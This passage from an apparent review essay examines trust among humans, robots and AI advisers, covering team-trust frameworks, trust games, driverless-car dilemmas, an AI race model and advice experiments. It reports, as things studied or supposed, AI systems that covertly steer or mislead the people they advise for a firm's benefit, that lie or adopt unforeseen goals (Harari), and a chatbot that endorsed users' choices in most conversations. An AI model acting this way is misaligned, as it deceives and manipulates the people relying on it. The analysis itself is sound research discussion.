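A designer could have used such a table to examine how aircraft stay apart in the last half minute before a possible collision. TCAS and the controller can each choose a direction, but TCAS needs the pilots to fly the manoeuvre, and the controller needs to know whether TCAS has already chosen. In 2002 only the pilots could tell him, at the moment when they were busiest. The table would have shown that the controller needed support that nobody could reliably give him.

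Baber and colleagues tried their version in a computer simulation of four agents in a maze. One agent can collect the red squares as tokens, but the same squares trap other agents until a teammate frees them. The team's goal is for everyone to escape by the shortest route, while an individual agent may gain more by collecting tokens. In the simulation, trust between the agents rose and fell as they pursued these goals. The simulation involved no people, and the researchers chose the agents' abilities, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it helps a real team.

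They also suggest that the best agent for a job may be the wrong choice if its teammates do not trust it. Suppose one robot finds a safe route 90% of the time, but its teammates follow it only 60% of the time. Another finds a safe route 80% of the time, and they follow it 95% of the time. The first leads them safely 54% of the time and the second 76%. The team should use the second robot for now, although persuading people to follow the first would be better still.

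### Enough trust for the task

Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, propose that a team should aim for enough trust to do the task at hand. To satisfice is to settle for a result that is good enough. They divide trust into three components, which they take from earlier work by Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh:

- **Capability** is whether a teammate is the most appropriate one for the task in the present situation.
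- **Predictability** is whether the teammate is acting in a way that suits the situation and fits the team's goals and principles.
- **Integrity** is whether the teammate is acting to support the team and its principles.

A rescue robot can fall short on any one of these. It may be unable to climb stairs, or it may climb them well but leave when nobody expects it to. It may also be capable and predictable, yet always save its battery instead of checking a room for a colleague.

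Hunt and colleagues apply integrity, which usually describes a person's character, to single actions. A robot can then judge a teammate's integrity without a theory of what the teammate is thinking. An action that serves only the agent may be neutral when it affects nobody else, but count against the agent when the agent could have helped a teammate instead. An agent's reputation is the record of these judgements. Each team member would keep estimates of the others and update them as it observed or heard about their actions.

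Hunt and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that trust in a whole team is only as strong as its weakest part. But if a task involves only some members, weak trust elsewhere in the team need not delay it. In a team of four, each member has to trust three others, which makes 12 trust relationships, while a task for two members involves only two. If each relationship has an independent 90% chance of being strong enough, all 12 are strong enough about 28% of the time, compared with 81% for the two. This advantage would shrink if distrust of one teammate spread to the others.

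Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, add that a team can reduce how much trust a task requires. If people do not trust an unreliable drone to fly near civilians, one of them can take the controls. They might still let a slow rover map an empty building by itself. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when to transfer control. During the mission, each robot would estimate how far it can trust its teammates and how far they trust it. It could explain itself or hand over control if their trust fell too low, and warn them about its limits if they trusted it too much.

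Researchers have tested only a small part of this. The 2023 paper describes an experiment in which people and wheeled robots would search an area for hazards, with the robots also rewarded for saving energy, but it reports no results. Webb and Hunt report one study with 22 participants, who each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. The researchers tracked everyone's movements and, in one condition, interrupted communication with the robots. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most.

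Webb and Hunt suspect that the interruption damaged trust and so made coordination harder. But they also suggest that moving in step can build trust, and a correlation cannot show which effect was at work. The study examined a possible gauge of trust, but no one has yet shown that a team would do better by acting on it. One participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust," which suggests that trust may not rise and fall as smoothly as the framework requires.

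Even if the framework works, it would help with only some dilemmas. A team can work around a member it distrusts if it can do the task without that member. The Tupolev's crew could not, because the controller and TCAS were both involved in the same task.

### Where the choice goes

A sceptic may object that these designs merely hand the choice to somebody else. The Lufthansa crew did not have to choose between three sensors, because a designer had already written a software rule that two matching sensors take precedence over a third. Signed orders save a lieutenant from judging the commander's honesty only if he can trust whoever makes and guards the keys. In a team that manages trust, somebody has to decide how much trust is enough.

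Lamport and colleagues' own account of how to build such systems partly supports this objection. A signature is a piece of data, so they accept that nobody can guarantee that a faulty processor will never produce a valid one. A processor that has seen a signed message can also repeat it, so an order to attack on Monday could be sent again on Tuesday unless each order carries its own number. If messages pass through a switching network, the switches may be faulty too, and the generals' problem arises again. The procedures also need deadlines, so that a traitor cannot block a decision by staying silent. Deadlines require synchronized clocks, and synchronizing clocks when some processors are faulty is as hard as the original problem.

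Supporters of this view reply that it matters who has to choose and how much they have to take on trust. With a suitable signature scheme, a processor that malfunctions at random is no more likely to produce a valid signature than if it guessed. For 64-bit signatures, that chance is about one in 18 billion billion. Protecting a key from a deliberate attacker is harder, but still a narrower task than ensuring every general is honest.

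Designers also have time that crews lack, and they can correct a mistake for everyone at once. On 9 December 2014, about five weeks after the Lufthansa flight, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, ordered airlines to adopt a new emergency procedure for the whole A320 family. If the protection wrongly pushes the nose down, the crew disable the protection by switching off two of the three data units. They do not have to work out which vane is correct, but they still have to decide that the protection is wrong and that the aircraft is not about to stall. The Lufthansa crew had evidence about this that did not come from the vanes, because they had checked their airspeed against the handbook's figures for pitch and engine power.

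The same episode shows how a correction can fall short. EASA's *Blocked AOA Probes* (2012) had set out a similar procedure for some aircraft in this family nearly two years before the flight, but the Lufthansa crew searched their handbook and found nothing that fitted their situation. A design mistake also affects every aircraft built to that design, so moving the choice from crews to designers tends to replace errors that each affect one flight with rarer errors that many aircraft share.

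A good design should let people see the readings it has rejected. At 08:11, about seven minutes after the Lufthansa aircraft began to descend, it automatically sent technicians the angles from all three vanes. The technicians told the crew 41 minutes later that two of the vanes might be frozen. The computers could have detected the fault earlier if they had checked whether each reading was changing, since a working vane moves when an aircraft turns or dives. Designers can add that check now that they know about the fault, but they can't add checks for faults nobody has imagined yet.

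## The view that the parties' interests are the problem

The copilot who crashed Germanwings flight 9525 operated the autopilot competently. More skill would not have made him safer to rely on, because he used his skill against the people on board. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that someone deciding whom to trust should ask whose interests each party serves before asking how often it is right. The other views mostly assume that the parties share a goal. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot's only aim is to produce what the human values.

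A good track record can hide a conflict of interest. Suppose a bank uses a program to recommend mortgages, and for 95 customers in 100 the loan that suits them best also earns the bank the most. The program recommends that loan to those 95 and a worse but more profitable loan to the other five. It is right 95% of the time, while an honest broker is right 90% of the time, but those five customers would still do much better with the broker. Making the program more accurate would not help them, because the bad advice they get is not an error.

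### Trusting someone who gains by letting you down

Economists study this problem with the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe devised. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender passes any amount *s* to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it on the way. The receiver then returns any amount *r*, and the game ends. The players finish with these sums:

- Sender: 10 − *s* + *r*
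- Receiver: 10 + 3*s* − *r*

A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, so both keep their $10. Each would have had $20 if the sender had sent everything and the receiver had returned half of her $40. The sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum. If he thinks she will return either half of that sum or nothing, he should send money only if the chance that she returns half is above two thirds.

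The receiver needs no ability except to hand back money, so her competence cannot explain why senders send it. Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of 32 senders in the original experiment sent something, and the average was $5.16. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications from 35 countries, with more than 23,000 participants, and found that people in many places regularly sent substantial amounts. According to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, such results suggest that many people expect others to reciprocate even when they will never meet again.

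*Trust games* reports in its highlights that people sent less money when they played with a simulated counterpart. They may have trusted it less, or they may have been less generous, since some of the money people send to a human is probably a gift, and a simulated player cannot enjoy a gift. The amount sent therefore measures both trust and generosity.

A machine programmed to maximise its own winnings would behave like the selfish receiver. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers warns in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) that such programs will deliberately exploit their partners if their measure of success leaves out trust and the welfare of society. He fears that widespread use of such programs would make people less willing to cooperate at all.

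Repeated dealings can make cooperation more profitable for the machine. Suppose the sender passes $10 every round for as long as the receiver returns half of the $30. A receiver that cooperates gains $15 a round, while one that keeps everything gains $30 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation earns more on average if the chance of another round is always above 50%. This protects a regular customer, but it protects a one-time customer only if the machine's other customers would hear about the betrayal.

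Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, apply the same reasoning to a person deciding whether to let a car drive itself. If she trusts the car, her payoff is 50 if it works and −100 if it fails. If she drives manually and has an accident that the car would have avoided, her payoff is −50, which includes her regret. If she drives manually and then hears that the automatic mode does not work, her payoff is 30. With these payoffs, she should trust the car if the chance that it works is above about 57%.

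Razin and Feigh also assign the car payoffs, which can represent those of its owner, manufacturer, designer or insurer. The car gets 30 for repaying the driver's trust and −50 for failing her, so here the manufacturer wants what the driver wants. But if skipping some tests saved the manufacturer 90 on the same scale, selling a car that fails would bring it 40, more than the 30 from one that works. The driver's payoffs would not change, so she would have to look at the manufacturer's to notice the danger.

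### Two machines that each serve their own side

Loyalty does not solve the problem either, as a game by the psychologist Michael Smithson (2018) illustrates. Two opposing military machines, A and B, each choose between two strategies, and up to 1,000 people on each side may die. Each machine counts a death on its own side as −4 and an enemy death as +1. If they choose A2 and B2, for example, 1,000 people on A's side die and there is a 50% chance that 1,000 on B's side die, so A's expected payoff is −3,500. The table gives the payoffs in thousands, with A's first.

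| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | −1, −1.5 | −2, 0.5 |
| **A2** | 1, −2 | −3.5, −3 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A1 and B1 mean holding back, like swerving, and A2 and B2 mean attacking, like driving straight on. Each machine does best if it attacks while the other holds back, and worst if both attack. Smithson writes that A1-B2 is best for A and A2-B1 is best for B, but by his own figures it is the other way round.

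Smithson's machines choose by adding up the payoffs of each strategy, which amounts to treating the opponent's two moves as equally likely. A's expected payoff is then −1.5 for holding back and −1.25 for attacking, while B's is −1.75 for holding back and −1.25 for attacking. Both therefore attack and get their worst result.

The conclusion depends on that even weighting. A should attack only if B's chance of holding back is above 3/7, and B should attack only if A's is above 1/3. A machine that expected its opponent to attack would therefore hold back. Game theorists look instead for an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual attack is not an equilibrium in this game. There are two equilibria in which one machine attacks and the other holds back, and a third in which both choose at random. In the third, A holds back with probability 1/3 and B with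 probability 3/7, so both attack with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or about 38%. Better reasoning about the opponent therefore makes mutual attack less likely but does not rule it out.

Smithson also claims that the game is Chicken whatever positive values the machines put on casualties, which is too strong. For the game to be Chicken, B, for instance, must value its own side's lives at more than twice the enemy's. If B valued them at one and a half times the enemy's, it would do better to attack whatever A did.

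The machines' values can also determine whether they attack. If the opponent is as likely to attack as to hold back, A's side can expect 500 deaths whichever strategy A chooses, and the same is true of B's side by B's estimates. Each machine then attacks only because it counts enemy deaths as a gain. Its human teammates may care only about getting home, and they might not know that this was the reason for the attack.

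They also wouldn't find the danger by inspecting their own machine, because it calculates correctly and gives their lives far more weight than the enemy's. Smithson asks how they are to know when such dilemmas will arise, or how often. Honest communication between the machines would be a remedy, but he points out that it may be available to networked cars and not to enemies at war.

### One car with two people to protect

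A single driverless car may have to serve people with opposed interests. Its passenger relies on it to keep her alive, and so does a pedestrian in front of it. If the car can avoid killing several pedestrians only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger, it cannot protect everyone who relies on it.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put such cases to Americans in six online surveys. They call a car utilitarian if it minimises the number of deaths, even when that means sacrificing its passenger. In their first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

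People were much less keen to own such a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for a utilitarian one. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged its morality, 50 when they considered it for other people's cars and 33 when they considered buying it.

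Each buyer would like other people to make the sacrifice. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but the participants disliked that too. Among the 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a rule requiring utilitarian software and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could therefore cause more deaths by delaying safer cars.

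A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose 10,000 people a year would die if humans drove every car, and driverless cars cause 90% fewer deaths, the most optimistic estimate that Bonnefon and colleagues cite. If half of all cars are driverless, about 5,500 people die. Now suppose the rule reduces the driverless share to 40%. Human drivers then cause 6,000 deaths, so the rule would increase total deaths even if it prevented every death involving a driverless car.

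These surveys asked people about imaginary cars in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that opinion might change. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the utilitarian car, and that most cars carry only one person. In *Understanding passenger acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2023), participants usually showed no preference among software that favoured the passenger, software that favoured several pedestrians and software that chose at random.

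*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most people who took the passenger's perspective favoured sacrificing the passenger. The conflict of interest is real, but buyers may be less selfish about it than the original surveys suggest.

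Manufacturers seem to expect selfish buyers. *All things equal*, a study of experts on driverless cars, reports that Mercedes-Benz announced it would put occupants' safety before that of other road users. It also mentions a Google patent for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk.

The patent matters more than it may seem, because choices between certain deaths are very rare. Kuipers objects that such scenarios force a choice between two terrible outcomes when a wider view would offer a better one. For example, a car could slow down in a narrow street before anybody stepped out. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* likewise argues that researchers have neglected how likely each party is to be hurt. But a wider view does not remove the conflict between the parties' interests. Driving slowly makes the passenger's journey longer, and a car that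 moves away from a lorry may move closer to a cyclist. Software has to divide small risks like these between people on every journey.

### Advice that allows for other advice

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) examines how an adviser may change its advice when it expects to compete with another adviser. People who consult both may assume that each gives the advice it would have given alone. In the paper's scenario, an employee has to estimate a number. Her firm's system gives her a recommendation, and she may also ask a personal assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The firm can predict the assistant's answer by asking it the same question, but does not know whether she will consult it.

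She takes a weighted average of her own first estimate and whatever advice she has. The firm wants her answer to land on a target *T*. Let *m* be her first estimate, *P* the assistant's figure, and *a* the weight she gives the firm relative to her own estimate. The firm's best recommendation is then:

*T* + (*T* − *m*)/*a* + Δ(*T* − *P*)

The middle term corrects for her first estimate. The last one pushes against the assistant, and Liu and Sinchaisri call this counteraction. Its strength depends on the probability *p* that she consults the assistant and on *t*, the weight of the assistant relative to the firm and her own estimate together:

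Δ = (1 + 1/*a*) × *pt* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)² + *p*]

Suppose the firm's target and her first estimate are both 100, the assistant's estimate is 130, and she averages all the figures she has. If she never consults the assistant, the firm should recommend 100. If she always does, it should recommend 70, because 100, 70 and 130 average 100. If she consults it half the time, the firm's best compromise is to recommend about 91. She then answers about 95 without the assistant and 107 with it, so the firm misses its target either way.

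The firm can steer her exactly only if it knows whether she will seek a second opinion. In this example, its average loss is greatest when she seeks one 60% of the time. Its loss also grows as she trusts the assistant more. However, the firm eventually counteracts the assistant less, because doing so achieves little once the assistant dominates her decision.

The target may be the true answer or whatever suits the firm. If the true answer is 100, the firm is protecting her from the assistant's mistake, but if it is 130, the firm is misleading her. The firm recommends 91 in both cases, so she cannot tell from the recommendation which it is doing.

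Liu and Sinchaisri tested part of this in an online game that 69 participants played as a university course assignment. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When players saw advice from both AIs, they gave an average weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the city's AI and 0.28 to the personal AI in their final forecasts.

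In some rounds, players had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Over the ten rounds that required a code, twenty players never obtained the advice and three always did. In the model, everyone is equally likely to consult the assistant, but a firm that learned its employees' habits could predict much more accurately who would consult it. The model implies that the employees with the most regular habits would be the easiest to steer.

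To test counteraction, the researchers placed the city AI's figure as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 560, the city AI recommended 440. They did not tell players about this policy. The average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. The difference of about 5.5 is too uncertain to establish a benefit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5.

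Players' first forecasts help explain why the errors did not cancel. With the average weights, a player who first guessed 400 in the example above would finish at about 460. Her first guess accounts for 35 of the 40 points of error.

The experiment covers only the benevolent case, because the researchers always steered players towards the truth. In the rounds that tested counteraction, they also showed the personal AI's advice automatically, so the city's AI did not have to allow for players not seeing it. The theory also assumes that the employee never suspects the firm of adjusting its advice and that her trust stays fixed. But people tend to trust sources less when they openly disagree, so an employee who keeps seeing 70 beside 130 might start to doubt both.

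### Distrusting rivals and trusting machines

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), a talk he gave in Beijing, the historian Yuval Noah Harari accuses leading AI developers of misplacing their trust. He says he routinely asks them why they are moving so fast despite the risks, and almost all reply that they would prefer to be careful but cannot trust their competitors to slow down. He also asks whether they could trust the superintelligent machines they are building, and the same people assure him that they could. A personal page, *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes a WIRED interview in which he gave the same account of why developers hurry.

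Harari thinks this is backwards. People have thousands of years of experience with one another and have learned to cooperate with strangers on a vast scale. They have almost no experience with AI, and even early systems can lie and adopt goals that their developers did not foresee. He concedes that developers can try to design safe systems, but he defines AI by its capacity to learn and change by itself, so he does not think its design can guarantee how it will behave later.

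His evidence is his own report of private conversations, which nobody else can check. The charge of paradox also has a good reply. A developer can design, test and restrict his own system but not a rival, and it is consistent to trust something one partly controls more than someone one does not control at all.

In fact, a developer may have a reason to race even if he does not trust his machine very much. Suppose a hurried system has a 70% chance of staying under human control and a careful one 95%. Whoever finishes first determines the outcome. A hurried developer always beats a careful one, and two who work at the same pace are equally likely to win. Winning with a controllable system is worth 1, losing to a rival with a controllable system is worth 0.5, and loss of control is worth 0. The developer can expect these values:

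| | Rival hurries | Rival is careful |
|---|---|---|
| He hurries | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| He is careful | 0.35 | 0.71 |

He should be careful only if he is at least 93% sure that his rival will be. Otherwise he should hurry, even though he expects a 30% chance of disaster from his own machine. The numbers have the same structure as the stag hunt, so both rivals could slow down if they trusted each other enough. This supports Harari's remedy of building more trust between humans before building superintelligent machines.

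The remedy fails if losing is slightly worse, worth 0.4 instead of 0.5, because hurrying is then better whatever the rival does. Both developers would hurry even if they fully trusted each other to be careful, and each would get 0.49 instead of the 0.67 they would get if both were careful. They would need an enforceable agreement to get the higher payoff.

### What commitment, verification and disclosure can repair

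Disclosure helps most when one party has hidden its aim. If the firm in Liu and Sinchaisri's model told the employee its rule and the numbers it had assumed, she could work back from its recommendation of 91 to the answer it wanted her to reach, 100. But unless she could check the facts, she still would not know whether 100 was the true answer or just the one that suited the firm.

Verification can establish that a machine has the goal its owner claims. It could reassure a car buyer that the manufacturer had not secretly sold her a utilitarian car, but the same finding would alarm a pedestrian, because it would prove that the car put somebody else first. Even a sound inspection can go out of date if the system keeps learning, which is Harari's worry about safe design.

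Commitment removes the temptation to betray. If the receiver in the trust game could sign a binding promise to return half of the tripled sum, the sender could safely send all $10. He would finish with $15 and she with $25, so she would gain by giving up her freedom to cheat.

In Smithson's game, commitment is more dangerous. If A can prove to B that it will attack, B's best response is to hold back. But B has the same incentive to commit, and if both commit at once, both attack, which is the outcome each was trying to avoid. A joint commitment works better. The machines could agree to toss a coin to decide which one attacks and which holds back. Neither gains by ignoring the result, and their average payoffs are −0.5 and −0.75, better than the −1 and −1.5 they get if both always hold back. TCAS avoids a similar clash by coordinating its advisories. Enemies would need a channel they both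 trusted, and people on one side or the other would still die.

An agreement among developers in a race would need penalties as well as promises. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) cites research in which people contributed far more to a shared fund when they could punish those who did not. But an enforcer of an AI agreement would have to find out who was cheating, and it would have interests of its own. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects to state control of AI for the second reason, arguing that a government might turn the machines against citizens who disobeyed it.

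## Whom people follow when a human and a machine disagree

To follow the more reliable of two parties, people have to recognise which one it is, often quickly. Real conflicts provide only incomplete evidence on whether people can do this. For example, the European radar data on TCAS don't include what controllers said. Relevant experiments are also rarer than they seem. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* concluded that researchers had not sufficiently examined how people use advice when human and AI advisers disagree.

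Many experiments give two groups the same advice and tell one group that it came from a human and the other that it came from a machine. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues did this with stock price forecasts in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009). This design isolates the effect of the label, but no participant has to choose between a human and a machine. People might accept 60% of suggestions under either label and still side with the human every time the two disagree.

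A researcher can observe the dilemma only by giving one person conflicting advice from a human and a machine. Even recent studies often don't do this. In Liu and Sinchaisri's study, the city managers got advice from a human expert in some rounds, but never in the same round as advice from either AI.

### Conflicting advice from both parties

The earliest of these experiments used very simple machines, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, asked 40 people to choose a route for a military convoy. A human aid told them which route to take, while an automated map gave them information that could favor a different one. Participants relied less on the human when the routes carried a higher risk of attack, which suggests they relied more on the map. But they reported no difference in how much they intended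 to rely on each.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* (2016) gave the convoy task to 126 students and found what seems to be the opposite result. The map favoured the route with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby, while an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended a different one. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map did not depend on how risky they thought it was. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less.

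However, the two studies measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded what people did. Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation had felt, and analysed their trust ratings instead of their choice of route. A student could trust the officer and still take the map's route. Pearson and colleagues also doubted that the human aid in the earlier study had given consistent recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether danger makes people favour the machine or the human.

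People can also rely too little on both the human and the machine. Participants did so in Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, when they screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person.

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight people give to human advice, AI advice and their own evidence. Sixty American adults played an assistant physician who had to tell appendicitis from diverticulitis, a bowel disease. In each of 52 cases, they saw one symptom and the diagnoses of up to three clinicians, some human and some AI. The researchers told them that the symptom and each clinician pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time. Participants earned 2 pence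 for each correct diagnosis and 3 pence for a well-judged confidence rating.

In some cases, the symptom and one clinician pointed to one disease and two other clinicians pointed to another, so both diseases were equally likely. Participants followed the symptom 69% of the time when a human agreed with it and two AIs disagreed, and 57% of the time when an AI agreed with it and two humans disagreed. In simpler cases, one human and one AI disagreed and the symptom broke the tie. Participants followed the symptom 87% of the time when the human agreed with it and 81% when the AI did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

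Zhong and colleagues also used the confidence ratings to estimate how heavily participants weighted each source. A weight of 1 means they used the source exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. Human clinicians had a weight of 1.00, AI clinicians 0.87 and the symptom 1.41. In effect, participants treated an AI clinician as if it were right about 65% of the time and their own symptom as if it were right about 73% of the time. The preference for humans was small: if one human and one AI disagreed and there was no symptom, these weights would give the human's diagnosis a probability of just over 52%. Participants overweighted their own symptom by about three times as much as they underweighted AI clinicians.

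The researchers attribute the extra weight participants gave to the human clinicians' advice to social influence, but they acknowledge that participants may have thought this advice was more accurate, despite what they were told in the instructions. In a second study, the researchers varied the accuracy of the sources, so that participants might have to weigh several less accurate AIs against one very accurate human. The preference for humans disappeared, but participants gave the advice less weight than it deserved.

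The consequences of a mistake may matter more than who is advising. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung scan had found a small growth. One party judged the risk of cancer to be 1–2% and advised another scan in six months. In versions where the two parties disagreed, the other put the risk at 5–15% and advised further imaging immediately.

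| Advice | Share who chose immediate imaging |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advises waiting | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 37% |
| AI advises immediate imaging, radiologist advises waiting | 52% |
| Radiologist advises immediate imaging, AI advises waiting | 64% |

When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, most people chose immediate imaging whichever one recommended it. But they gave the radiologist more weight, as the share choosing imaging was about 12 percentage points higher when the radiologist recommended it than when the AI did. Choosing imaging is reasonable if missing a cancer is much worse than having a needless scan, though some participants may simply have liked medical tests. Those who generally prefer aggressive treatment agreed more with the radiologist who advised immediate imaging and less with the one who advised waiting.

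By contrast, 82.5% of the 833 students surveyed in *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* agreed that a physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% thought the algorithm's should. Most focus group participants in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* would choose a radiology practice that used AI, but they wanted physicians to keep making the final diagnosis. These answers may express a view about who should be in charge, and the same people might still get the extra scan if an AI warned them of cancer.

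### The same advice under different labels

Experiments that label the same advice as human or AI help to explain why people's preferences vary so much. The largest set dates from 2021, before the current generation of language models. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 online workers for the experiments in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022). Participants answered a question, saw advice and could then change their answer. The advice was always the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random adjustments, but half the participants believed that an AI had produced it. The researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate.

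| Task | Party that most participants thought better at it | Accuracy before advice | Gain with "human" advice | Gain with "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI (67%) | 65.7% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Recognising a city | AI (62%) | 72.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Judging someone's income | AI (66%) | 70.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Spotting sarcasm | Human (80%) | 73.1% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

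Participants were more likely to act on advice if it seemed to come from the party they expected to do better at that task. Once they decided to use it, they changed their answers by similar amounts whether it was labeled as human or machine advice. This suggests that people judge each party by its reputation for the task rather than having a fixed preference for humans or machines. That reputation can mislead them. In this experiment it was no guide to the quality of the advice, because the advice was identical and participants had heard the same accuracy figure for both sources.

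Clinicians do not consistently favour other clinicians either. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* found that clinicians assessing descriptions of patients with advanced cancer gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than as another clinician's. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI's suggestion had a statistically significant effect on their prescriptions, while seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. This does not prove that the AI influenced them more than the other doctors did, because an effect only slightly smaller than a significant one can fall short of significance. *Do as AI say* found no preference either way. Physicians tended to agree with the advice they received, and often failed to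 reject it when it was wrong.

A live conversation gives an adviser more ways to win trust than a label does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided alone. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

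Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the AI's average rating was higher than about four fifths of the ratings for humans. Despite this greater trust in the AI, donations hardly differed. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

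One explanation is that the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amount, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 when they suggested one. The AI seems to have adapted to the person it was talking to, because when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. It also endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words as they did, so its high ratings may partly reflect effort. Only 64% of the participants who talked to a human believed that they had, but the main results were the same among those who did. Since no participant heard from both advisers, the experiment can't show whom participants would have followed if the two had disagreed.

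### Advice from several machines

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether consulting several AIs helps people make predictions. Each of the 348 participants in Japan made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. After giving a first answer, they saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

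People did better with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. For reoffending, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. If advisers were independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the researchers had trained all the AIs for a task on the same 500 cases, so the AIs probably shared some mistakes.

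Agreement among the AIs affected participants more than how many AIs there were. When three AIs unanimously contradicted participants' first answers about income, participants switched to the AIs' answer 84% of the time on average. When one of the three agreed with a participant's first answer, participants switched to the majority's answer 44% of the time. Unanimity had a similar effect in the other two tasks. With five AIs, advice improved accuracy when they split four to one, but not when they split three to two. A three-to-two majority of independent advisers would be as reliable as a single adviser, so participants may have benefited less from it than they could have. Some complained that disagreement among the AIs confused them.

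In another part of the study, Tsuchiya and Baba presented the AIs as more human-like. Participants found them more useful in some tasks, but their own accuracy did not change on average.

Many personal decisions have no correct answer, and in those cases people may choose an adviser for its reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, but based its reasons on a competing value. The second used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite decision. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the money would support the children. The third recommended the favoured decision and based its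 reasons on the participant's values.

Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, choosing it 40% of the time and each of the other two about 30%. When they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched both their reasons and their decision, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. People may want an AI that acts for them to agree with them, even if they welcome disagreement from one that only advises. However, Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so the "opposite" decision may sometimes have been the one the participant wanted.

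### Whether people pick the party that is right

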